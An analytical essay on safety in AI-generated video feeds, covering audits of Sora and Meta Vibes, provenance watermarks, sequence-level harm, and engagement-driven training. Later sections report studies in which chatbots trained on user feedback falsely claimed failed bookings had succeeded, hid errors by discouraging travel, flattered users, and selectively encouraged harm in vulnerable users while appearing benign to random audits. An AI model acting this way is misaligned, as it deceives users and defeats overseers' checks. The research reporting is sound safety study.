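Two weeks after Sora's launch, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested whether it would make fake news (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). They took 20 false claims that had recently spread online, leaving out those about named public officials because Sora's rules already covered them, and tried each claim up to three times. Sora produced a video for 11 claims on the first attempt and for 16 within three. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl.

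With only 20 claims, the 80% success rate is imprecise, but it is still very far from the miss rates of 5% or less in OpenAI's table. The main reason is probably that the two tests measured different things. None of OpenAI's six categories covers false news. A clip of an official tearing up ballots could be a scene from a political drama, and the harm comes from passing it off as a real event. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. A news-like feed would therefore need some way of checking facts as well as pictures. (Google's design for "My Channel" can add current news to its prompts, so the problem isn't limited to users with bad intentions.)

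Repeated attempts also increase the chance of getting a bad video past a check. If the check misses 5% of bad videos and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has a 14% chance of getting at least one through.

The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, ran 50 hateful or extremist prompts through four video generators between August and October 2025. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 ten, Hedra's model two and the original Sora none. Even Sora 2 therefore accepted 40% of the prompts. Many prompts used coded references that an ordinary viewer might not recognize, and the ADL counted a prompt as accepted even when the video did not match it. Both points help explain why OpenAI's own figure for extremism and hate was so much better.

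Sora did well at blocking unauthorized likenesses of public figures. At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless those people had consented through a feature called cameo. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six AI tools to show 15 public figures at a protest. Sora made no video of a person unless the request tagged that person's cameo. Meta's AI blocked only one of the 15, Taylor Swift. Consent is a clear rule that software can enforce, so Sora's result supports the case for checks at creation. Meta's result suggests that control over a generator is of little use if the company allows almost everything. However, Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, got around Sora's protection within a day of launch.

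The tests described so far began with a request for a harmful video. Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, also checked what Sora showed users who hadn't requested one. Its researchers opened four accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. They generated 22 harmful videos, including ones about drug use, self-harm and school shootings. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that Sora also showed the accounts antisemitic, racist and violent clips within minutes of sign-up.

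The recommended clips are the more serious finding for a feed, because they had passed the check at creation, the scan of the feed and the protections for teenagers. OpenAI had said in the system card that it aimed to keep the whole public feed suitable for under-18s. But Ekō's summary does not report how many requests Sora refused or how many clips the researchers watched, so the test shows that these failures happened but not how often they happened to ordinary teenagers.

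There is less evidence about Vibes. *Is Meta AI Safe for Kids?*, by BrightCanary, a company that sells parental monitoring, describes an informal look at Meta AI's feed from a teenage account. Meta's filters had improved, but within minutes the feed showed a baby singing about drinking and drugs, and Santa with a gun. *Meta AI’s Vibes feature is flooding the platform with sexual videos*, a news report from March 2026 reposted by LexisNexis, describes sexualized videos of children and celebrities. If the report is right, Meta failed to enforce some of its most basic rules. Neither source is enough to estimate how common such videos were.

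### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI fixed some failures. After testing the original Sora, the ADL reported several prompts to OpenAI, and Sora 2 refused them. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard got Sora to make a lookalike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. NewsGuard repeated the request on several accounts five and six days later, and Sora refused every time. OpenAI did not confirm that it had changed anything, but the timing suggests that it had. A company that owns the generator can make such corrections quickly and for all users. The Washington Post (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to block copyrighted characters when rights holders asked.

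OpenAI loosened other restrictions. At launch, it restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. By March 2026, users could animate photos of family and friends if they declared that they had permission, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied especially strict checks to those videos, but it could not easily verify the declaration. It had also originally aimed to keep the public feed suitable for under-18s, whatever the viewer's age. By February, it described a feed for all users with an extra filter on teenagers' accounts. This change gave adults more freedom, but it made teenagers' safety depend more on OpenAI knowing which users were teenagers.

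### Marking where a video came from

Provenance marks are a second defence against videos that look harmless but mislead people about their origin. OpenAI put a moving visible watermark on downloaded videos, embedded a signed record in the file under an industry standard called C2PA, and kept internal search tools that could trace a picture or sound back to Sora.

Such marks matter mainly once a video leaves the app, and they have worked poorly there. NewsGuard removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes with a free tool. It also found three Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters that drew millions of views with the watermark intact, and many viewers still appeared to believe them.

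Embedded records depend on the generator to add them and on the platform that receives the video to disclose what they show. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports that one early tester found no C2PA record in watermarked Sora downloads. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms, only YouTube disclosed its origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

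Two larger audits show some improvement. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made items on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test with more than 200 items in March 2026. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. OpenAI's part of the system had become more reliable by then. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with its tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

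Meta did not appear to attach C2PA records to images and videos from meta.ai, the website that also carries Vibes. It does use invisible watermarks that its software can detect, as described in Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025), but other platforms can use them only if they have a detector. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged Meta to show the origin of media at scale, invest in better detection and write separate rules for AI-generated content.

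### Rules about what a video shows

Better classifiers and wider use of C2PA could fix many of these failures. But critics of item-level moderation argue that even if every check worked perfectly, some harm would still come from the sequence of videos or from who sees them, and OpenAI's rules hardly address either.

The February statement lists 14 kinds of content that OpenAI might keep out of the feed, including graphic violence, hateful content, bullying and dangerous challenges. Nearly all concern what a video shows. OpenAI also used safety in ranking posts, but it described the signal as whether a post was "considered violative or appropriate". A post could therefore be rated appropriate in general without any judgement about whether it was appropriate for a particular viewer after the last 30 videos they had watched.

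A few of the rules go further. One covers low-quality videos whose main purpose is "engagement bait", so a moderator has to consider what a video is for. Others cover content that glorifies depression, promotes unhealthy dieting or criticizes people's appearance. Those rules make sense mainly because such videos can harm a vulnerable viewer, especially through repetition. But a moderator still applies them to one video at a time, so a sad song or a healthy recipe breaks no rule, however many similar videos a depressed or anorexic viewer has already seen.

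The filter for teenagers varies by viewer, but only by age. Viewers could also ask for less of something, which helps if they notice the pattern and want it to stop.

OpenAI's parental controls came closest to governing the whole feed. Parents could turn off personalization and manage continuous scrolling, which OpenAI limited for teenagers by default. Turning off personalization stopped the system from fitting the feed to a teenager's interests as well as their weaknesses. The scrolling limit, as OpenAI described it, did not depend on whether the videos were cheerful or bleak, so it reduced exposure to both.

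## The case that harm lies in the sequence and the choice of viewer

The critics' argument begins with what a check on one video leaves out: the other videos in the feed and the person watching them.

### Forty dieting clips

An item classifier computes a score f(x) from a video x alone, and the platform blocks the video if the score is above a threshold. But the harm to a viewer may be a function h(x₁, …, x_T, u), where x₁ to x_T are the videos the viewer watches, in order, and u is the viewer's traits and state, such as age, health and mood.

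Suppose forty dieting clips break no rule. They show low-calorie lunches, calorie-counting tips and a morning weigh-in. A platform could show one clip each to forty people, among videos on other subjects, or show all forty to one woman who is recovering from an eating disorder. Each clip's score is the same either way, so any threshold gives the same result in both cases. Averaging or adding the scores makes no difference unless the platform does it separately for each viewer, and then it is no longer moderating item by item.

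The platform could still protect the woman by lowering the threshold until all forty clips fail. It would then also take them away from forty people who only wanted an idea for lunch. So item-level moderation can prevent this kind of harm, but only with a rule that is far too strict for most viewers. (Item checks still have plenty to do. A video that teaches people how to starve themselves is bad for almost anyone, and a check on that one video can catch it.)

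There is little long-term evidence on whether h varies like this, but feeds do concentrate such clips on such viewers. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review of the research, reports that the people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos and much more likely to receive them. The gap suggests that TikTok was responding to something other than likes, perhaps to how long people watched, and people can linger on videos they would rather not have seen. The 2024 study covered only 91 people, and its delivery figures don't show how the clips affected them, but they make the second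 scenario look realistic.

### Order, accumulation and targeting

The order of the videos, the number of similar ones, and the choice of viewer can each change h while every f(x) stays the same.

Order matters if the same videos would affect the same viewer differently in a different order. In interviews described in the review by Griffiths and colleagues, young people with a history of eating disorders said that recovery videos sometimes came before more harmful ones. A viewer who has just watched someone describe getting better may trust the next person who talks about food. The interviews are weak evidence about order itself, though, because the viewers had also seen more videos on the subject by the time the harmful ones appeared. An advertiser could use order deliberately. In the NextAds proposal, the hard sell for an espresso machine comes only after earlier ads have made a coffee routine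 at home look appealing.

Harm accumulates when similar videos do more harm together than any of them does alone. YouTube has identified categories that may be "innocuous as a single video" but a problem for some teenagers who watch many of them. They include videos that idealize certain body weights, fitness levels or physical features, and videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube introduced limits on such sequences for teenagers in autumn 2023. European Commission guidelines, published on EUR-Lex (2025), similarly ask platforms to protect minors from recommendations that are risky "particularly when encountered repeatedly", with dieting and unrealistic beauty standards among the examples. British law also recognizes cumulative harm, whether from one kind of content or a combination of kinds.

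People who have used such feeds describe the repetition itself as a problem. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 young people in Britain about high volumes of eating-disorder content on TikTok. In interviews with 31 adults described in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, one participant recalled watching a weight-loss story, and then "you move on to the next video and it's the same again". Revealing Reality's *Research into risk factors that may lead children to harm online* found that the most severe harm followed cumulative exposure rather than one-off incidents. The researchers worked backwards from cases in which children had been harmed, so their method can't show how many other children saw just as much without being harmed.

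Targeting matters if the same video is harmless to one person and harmful to another. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues separate harms that come from an ad's content from those that come from its context. A racist ad is bad wherever it appears. An ad for fatty food may be unobjectionable in general but wrong to aim at children, and a gambling ad may be wrong to aim at people in deprived areas. They also point out that harm can come from what a person doesn't see. If a system shows job ads to everyone except the people in one group, a classifier that scores each ad individually can't detect the harm, because the ads themselves may be fine and the problem is that the group never sees them.

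The woman with forty dieting clips is a case of both accumulation and targeting, but either can occur without the other. Sending her a single clip would still be targeting, and a healthy cook who received all forty would experience accumulation without much targeting. The remedies also differ. A platform can cap repetition without knowing anything about the viewer's health, but it needs some knowledge of the viewer to avoid bad targeting. It also needs a record of earlier clips to avoid showing them in a bad order.

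### Four features of manipulation

Critics often make the stronger charge that feeds can manipulate people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that these draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The features help show how much one can learn about manipulation from a single video.

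A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram of the system's choices, the viewer's state and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path from the choices to the reward runs through the viewer's state, the system has an incentive to change that state. The path is easy to find in Kuaishou's case because its formula counts clicks and purchases, so an ad that makes someone want a certain brand of nappies raises the reward. But the path is in the training set-up, not in the finished ad, which would look the same if it came from a system with a different reward.

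A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it, so Carroll and colleagues also require intent for manipulation. They define intent without claiming that the system has a mind. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. This excludes accidents, such as when a recommender trying random videos happens to show a harmful one. One possible test is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. That takes repeated experiments, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it would count as manipulation.

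Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A single video can provide some evidence of covertness, for example if it hides a sponsor. But the fifth ad in a planned series doesn't show whether the viewer knows that it is the fifth, or that the system chose it because they watched the fourth to the end.

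Harm is the feature that is easiest to see in a single item, such as a video that recommends drinking bleach. The harm of gradual influence is harder to establish, because it depends on how the person would have fared without it. People change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed corrects a false belief. Somebody has to choose what to compare against, perhaps a random feed, a chronological feed or no feed, and Carroll and colleagues argue that such choices contain value judgements.

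Time matters to most of these features. As the paper observes, a recommender can't addict somebody in a single step, but it might over many steps. Accuracy doesn't prevent harm either. In one of the paper's examples, a person tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a flight. A feed could do much the same to a nervous flyer by showing them twenty news clips that would each pass a fact check.

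A single video can therefore reveal some harm and a little covertness, but hardly anything about incentive or intent. This supports the critics, with two qualifications. First, some manipulation does fit into one item, such as clickbait or a post that provokes anger, and platforms have learned to rank these lower. Second, finding gradual manipulation requires looking at the sequence of videos someone watched, but even a full record would not show what the system was rewarded for or settle what counts as harm. Those questions require studying the system's training and arguing about values.

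### Harm with a perfect filter

A mathematical model makes the critics' case more precise. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), written in part by researchers at Meta, models a recommender that never shows a harmful item. Users can find harmful items only elsewhere on the internet, without the recommender's help. The paper examines whether such a recommender could still increase harm.

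At each step in the model, the user either accepts a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and picks something from the whole internet. A list of numbers, u, describes the user's tastes, and each item has its own list, v. An item's appeal is e^(v·u), which grows as the two lists align. The chance that the user accepts a recommendation is s/(s + c), where s is the total appeal of the recommended items and c is a constant. A larger c makes the user more likely to ignore the recommendations. The chance of harm is the chance that the user ignores them multiplied by harmful items' share of the total appeal of everything available.

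If a user's tastes never change, the recommender can affect harm only by keeping the user away from the rest of the internet, so the most clickable recommendations are also the safest. Chee and colleagues prove that this holds however heavily the recommender's objective penalizes harm.

The result changes once watching affects taste. In the model, the user's next profile is a weighted average of their original tastes, the item they just chose and their current profile:

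u(next) = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u(now)

A small invented example shows the effect. Three items are on a scale of interest in weight loss, with an ordinary cooking video at 0, a permitted dieting video at 1 and a harmful video, available only off the platform, at 2. The viewer starts at 0, so all three appeal to her equally. The parameters are α = 0.5, β = 0.15 and c = 1.

If the feed keeps offering cooking videos and she watches them, her profile stays at 0 and she accepts half of the recommendations. When she looks elsewhere, she picks the harmful video a third of the time, so the chance of harm at each step is about 17%. If she watches dieting videos instead, her profile climbs to 0.5, then 0.675, and settles near 0.77. She now accepts 68% of the recommendations, which keeps her on the platform more. But when she looks elsewhere, she picks the harmful video about 60% of the time, so the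 chance of harm at each step rises to 19%. Both feeds showed her only permitted videos, but the dieting feed got more clicks and led to more harm.

The researchers tested the idea on film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. They treated a film as harmful if it had the worst parental rating on IMDb in any category, such as violence or profanity. They then compared a policy that took changing tastes into account with one that chose the best film for each user's original tastes. The first policy had more clicks and less harm in every genre. In science fiction, clicks rose from 74.9% to 81.2% and harm fell from 5.4% to 3.7%. Across the genres, harm fell by roughly 15% to 31%. (The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is for a combined score, compared with random recommendations.)

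Chee and colleagues calculated the clicks and the harm in this test from the model rather than observing them in real viewers. They assumed that watching something pulls a person's tastes towards it, so their results can't be evidence that it does. A parental warning about swearing is also a poor stand-in for material that endangers somebody's health. The model does show that a perfect filter doesn't guarantee a harmless feed. If tastes respond to what people watch, a platform has to consider how the videos it permits change those tastes.

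### When each video has one viewer

This kind of harm doesn't require a generative model. An ordinary recommender can send one person forty existing clips, and Chee and colleagues' recommender only chooses items. Generating videos for each viewer adds a different problem, because several of the checks that back up item classifiers depend on many people seeing the same video.

User reports are the clearest case. The table again assumes that one viewer in 10,000 reports a harmful video and divides 100,000 viewings in three ways.

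| How the viewings divide | Expected reports | Chance that a given video gets any report | Chance that it gets two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 video with 100,000 viewers | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 videos with 1,000 viewers each | 10 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 videos with 1 viewer each | 10 | 0.01% | practically none |

In the first row, the first report arrives after about 10,000 viewings on average, and removing the video quickly would keep most of the remaining viewers from seeing it. In the last row, a report comes too late to protect anyone, and no second report will confirm it.

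The reporting rate would probably fall as well. Milano and colleagues observe that complaints about exploitative ads come mostly from people the ads wouldn't fool. A financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If the system shows the tax ad only to people in debt, the adviser never sees it. Those who do see it may be fooled, and people who share the prejudice in a sexist ad are unlikely to complain. They call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. They were writing about targeted advertising, but the fragmentation is about as complete as it can be when each video is made for one person.

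Matching also loses most of its value, since a video made for one viewer has no later copies to block. Virality alarms, which send a video for review when its audience grows unusually fast, would never go off.

Shared notes would also stop working for a video with a single viewer, because it would attract too few ratings and too little engagement. According to the documentation for X's Community Notes, a note gets no status label until it has at least five ratings. The system also uses the number of likes and reposts a post is likely to attract to help choose which notes to show raters. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, lists a minimum level of engagement as a possible condition for allowing notes on a post.

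This loss is limited because few posts display notes, even when the audience is large. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes that drew about 35 million ratings, or 80 per note. Only 10% of the notes ever appeared on their posts, and 30% of those later disappeared. An analysis cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never showed them to users. Meta excludes reels, ads, stories and posts with limited audiences from notes, according to its *Community Notes* page, so a personalized video feed on its apps would not have notes anyway.

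Generation also makes it harder to compare what different people see. On TikTok, a researcher can ask how often a given video reached people with eating disorders and how often it reached everyone else. If no two people share a video, the researcher must first sort the videos into kinds and then compare the totals. The answer depends partly on the sorting, since a clip about salad could count as cooking or as dieting. Comparing kinds of video can still be informative. Griffiths and colleagues did this on TikTok, even though its videos are shared, and found large differences.

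Courts often ask how an ad would affect a reasonable person. Lauren Willis, a legal scholar whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that this test fails when an ad is meant for one individual at one moment of the day. Companies that personalize this finely may also produce too many different experiences to monitor, or to reconstruct later for a court.

### Telling the classifier who is watching

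One reply is to give the classifier more information. A score f(x, u) that depends on both the video and the viewer can allow a dieting clip for one person and block it for another. That addresses targeting, but the fortieth clip still gets the same score as the first. If the classifier also receives the viewer's history, it can account for order and accumulation. In principle this answers the formal argument, because the classifier can now estimate how much harm each new video adds. A company can therefore keep its classifiers and give them better inputs, but this doesn't justify item-level moderation, because the classifier is now judging the trajectory, as the critics wanted.

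*First, do no harm* (2026) uses a simulation to test RankAid, a ranking method that accounts for how vulnerable the user is, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a conventional recommender, harmful items made up about 10% of the top ten recommendations at every level of vulnerability. With RankAid, they fell to zero as the simulated user's crisis deepened, while items with high therapeutic value rose from about 55% to nearly 95%. The result is encouraging, but the simulation supplied the vulnerability score. A real platform would have to infer it from behaviour, and would sometimes be wrong.

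Even a correct inference about a viewer's health raises objections. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that privacy is a reason for a platform not to infer whether someone has a disease, even when early help might benefit them. They also ask what a platform should do if it can tell that someone has an eating disorder and that person wants to watch dieting videos. Blocking the videos overrides an adult's choice on the basis of a guess about their health, but showing them may mean knowingly worsening an illness. The paper leaves this question open. A more accurate classifier would make it come up more often but would not settle it.

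Viewers can avoid part of this problem by telling the system what to leave out. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension in which users describe what harms them. In its main example, someone recovering from an eating disorder asks for protection from images of food. The software obscures or restyles the food in matching posts, marks each change and leaves other posts alone. In two user studies, people reported feeling safer and more in control. No company has to guess at a diagnosis, but the user has to disclose something sensitive to the software. The method also depends on people recognizing what harms them and wanting less of it. People with eating disorders don't always want less of it. According to the review by Griffiths and colleagues, some people in recovery understand how the algorithm works and still struggle to avoid its suggestions.

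YouTube's limits for teenagers apply to a whole age group, so the company needs to know a viewer's age but not their medical history. This is a sensible way to reduce accumulation, but it is imprecise. A teenager who simply enjoys fitness videos gets fewer of them, and even the reduced number could be too many for someone who is ill.

### Shared copies and large pools

Another reply is that few feeds will make a new video for every viewing. Kuaishou stores its generated ads and reuses them for people with similar predicted interests, so some viewers still see the same video. How many do depends on the size of these groups, which Kuaishou hasn't published. By the arithmetic above, at least one viewer would almost certainly report a harmful video if 100,000 people saw it, but probably not if only 1,000 did.

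But the system chooses the other viewers of a reused video because their predicted interests are alike, so they are not a random sample of the public. If it makes a fashion ad for anxious teenagers and reuses it a thousand times, the ad reaches a thousand people who are likely to share the same anxieties, and perhaps no teachers. Shared notes would also work less well, because they need raters who usually disagree. Reuse helps more with removing bad videos than with noticing them. It fully restores the value of matching and removal, because once somebody finds a bad video, the platform can delete it from the store and protect everyone who would have received it later.

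The most serious reply is that none of this is new. TikTok and YouTube already have enough videos to assemble a different feed for every person without generating any. Milano and colleagues were writing about ordinary targeted ads, and the people in the TikTok study were watching uploads. Many uploads also get little scrutiny from other users. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that most annotated posts on X attract only a few notes, while a small number attract many.

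This reply is right about where the problem came from. The argument about f and h applies equally to selection and to generation, so anyone who accepts it should already be worried about existing feeds. But the reply doesn't defend item-level moderation. It suggests that item-level moderation has been inadequate for longer than people had noticed.

It also understates what would change. On an ordinary platform, obscure videos escape attention, but popular ones make up much of what people watch, and many other viewers have had the chance to report those. If a feed made every video for one person, nobody else would have seen any of them. After forty clips, a recommender may also have none left that suit the woman's exact worries and have to show her something less precise or change the subject, whereas a generator can make a forty-first. The extra precision may not matter much to her, since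 TikTok already has enormous numbers of dieting videos.

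## The case for changing what the system is trained to maximize

Even a classifier that receives a viewer's whole history can react to a harmful pattern only after the system has started producing it. Some researchers would rather act earlier, by changing the reward used in training. They argue that a generator trained to maximize engagement can find harmful strategies that nobody requested or thought to write a rule against.

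### Why changing a viewer can pay

A system gains from changing a viewer when what it shows her now affects how she responds later, and its reward counts those later responses. In an invented example, a woman finishes 60% of videos on mixed subjects but only 40% of videos predicting a financial crash. After three crash videos she starts to worry, and from then on she finishes 90% of them. She would finish an average of six out of ten mixed videos, but 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5 out of ten crash videos.

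If the reward counts only the next response, the system never shows her the first crash video, because 40% is less than 60%. But if it adds up all ten responses, the best strategy is to make her worry. That strategy earns a higher total reward once the system plans more than five videos ahead. This can happen without any engineer intending it, even though worry is not part of the reward.

A short-horizon system, whose reward counts only the next response, can still end up showing the woman one crash video after another. If she happens to watch three on her own, more crash videos become the best choice at every step. But the system's training gives it no reason to steer her toward them in the first place.

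With a generator, training can also favour small changes in wording, pace or tone that no person would have thought to try.

When Stray and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, most deployed recommenders optimized for short-term outcomes. Kuaishou's published reward also scores each ad on the response to that ad. But companies want to optimize for longer-term outcomes, partly for good reasons, since clickbait can get clicks while driving customers away. According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), one advantage of generative recommenders is that they can directly optimize watch time, purchases and retention (whether people keep using the service).

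Retention is hard to train on because the result arrives late and has many causes, so companies use substitutes. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to actions that correlated with good long-term outcomes in past data. Pinterest's system, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), uses signals from what a user does next in the same series of interactions, such as a "rabbit hole" from one pin to another. Both methods move the reward away from the next click and towards keeping people on the service, though neither amounts to planning how to change somebody.

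*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) objects that such methods mostly define "long-term value" as retention or continued engagement. People can keep returning to a feed they wish they could leave.

### Early experiments with simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a long-horizon recommender would change its users' tastes. Their simulation represents tastes and items as compass bearings, and an item earns more engagement the closer its bearing is to the user's. Users start at around 130°. They choose more predictably when their tastes are near certain other bearings, which makes them easier to satisfy. They gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to serve well.

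The researchers scored each recommender on engagement. They then scored how well the items users chose matched the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers treated the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with original tastes | Fit with tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
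| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for change | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by concentrating users' tastes in one region. The items users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The short-horizon recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less.

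For the last row, Carroll and colleagues added both measures of fit to the reward:

R = E + ν₁ · E₀ + ν₂ · E_random

E is engagement under the user's current tastes, E₀ is the value of the same items under the original tastes, and E_random is their value under the tastes a random feed would have produced. All three had equal weight. This objective largely stopped the shift, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that the paper calls slight.

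A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it gave an unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36, so a company relying on such estimates could badly underestimate the problem.

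In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a system that generates text rather than choosing items. They started with a small Meta language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training made well-rated replies more likely. The four types of conversation were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics.

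The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, its tool failed, but users couldn't see that. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving the other users suitable advice. This result, the most important one for personalized feeds, held even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible. Treating the two groups differently earned the most reward because the majority preferred good advice. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would mostly see suitable advice.

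Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though the chatbot did better on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by questioning the weather in New York. This is good evidence that filters come too late, because the chatbot was still rewarded for hiding the error and learned a less obvious way to do it.

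However, these experiments also weaken the case for short horizons as a cure. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and a therapy chat had a single reply. The chatbot there had no later reward to gain from changing anybody. It exploited weaknesses the users already had. A short horizon removes the incentive to make a viewer anxious, but it leaves the incentive to show an anxious viewer whatever gets a response now. (The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable for them to learn much about longer-term manipulation.)

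### Later simulations

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. They had two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages.

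On social media, Qwen's trained version beat the original about 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's trained version won about 52.4% of the time, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Engagement training therefore doesn't always increase disinformation. The effect may depend on how the model wrote before training and on what this audience liked. The other measures of harm rose for both models, sometimes only slightly.

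*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the feedback loop between a generator and its viewers. A platform repeatedly retrains its generator on the content that users select. After each round, users' preferences move towards what the generator now makes, which affects what they select next. Retraining on recent choices is enough to create this loop, even if the generator doesn't plan ahead.

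### What happened with real users

Meta has shown that training on clicks works on real people, at least for text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the company improved a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text. Advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could see which wording drew more clicks. It trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

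For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate good ads. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a wide range of roughly 1% to 13%, but even a small gain is valuable on a platform that Meta has spent years optimizing. Advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations with the new model.

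The system in the trial was still very different from one that learns to change people. Meta trained the model once, on old data and total clicks, so it learned what works on Facebook users in general rather than on one person. An advertiser also had to approve each text. The paper reports clicks, views and how much advertisers used the tool, which doesn't show whether the new ads were more misleading or just better written.

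A second Meta experiment shows more of the side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the Meta AI chatbot trained partly to earn heart reactions. The reward already weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Adding predicted hearts with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

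The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so when training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These were harmless, but nobody had asked for them. The researchers also found that users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even correct ones, so the heart reward worked against safety and a separate safety reward had to compensate.

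In April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a model with a similar problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believed this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests before launch had looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It began withdrawing the model three days after completing the release.

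OpenAI made several changes at once, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, this was a deployed system, and ordinary product tests favoured the worse model. That matters for a video feed because its operator would use the same kinds of tests to decide which generator to keep.

### What simulated users can't show

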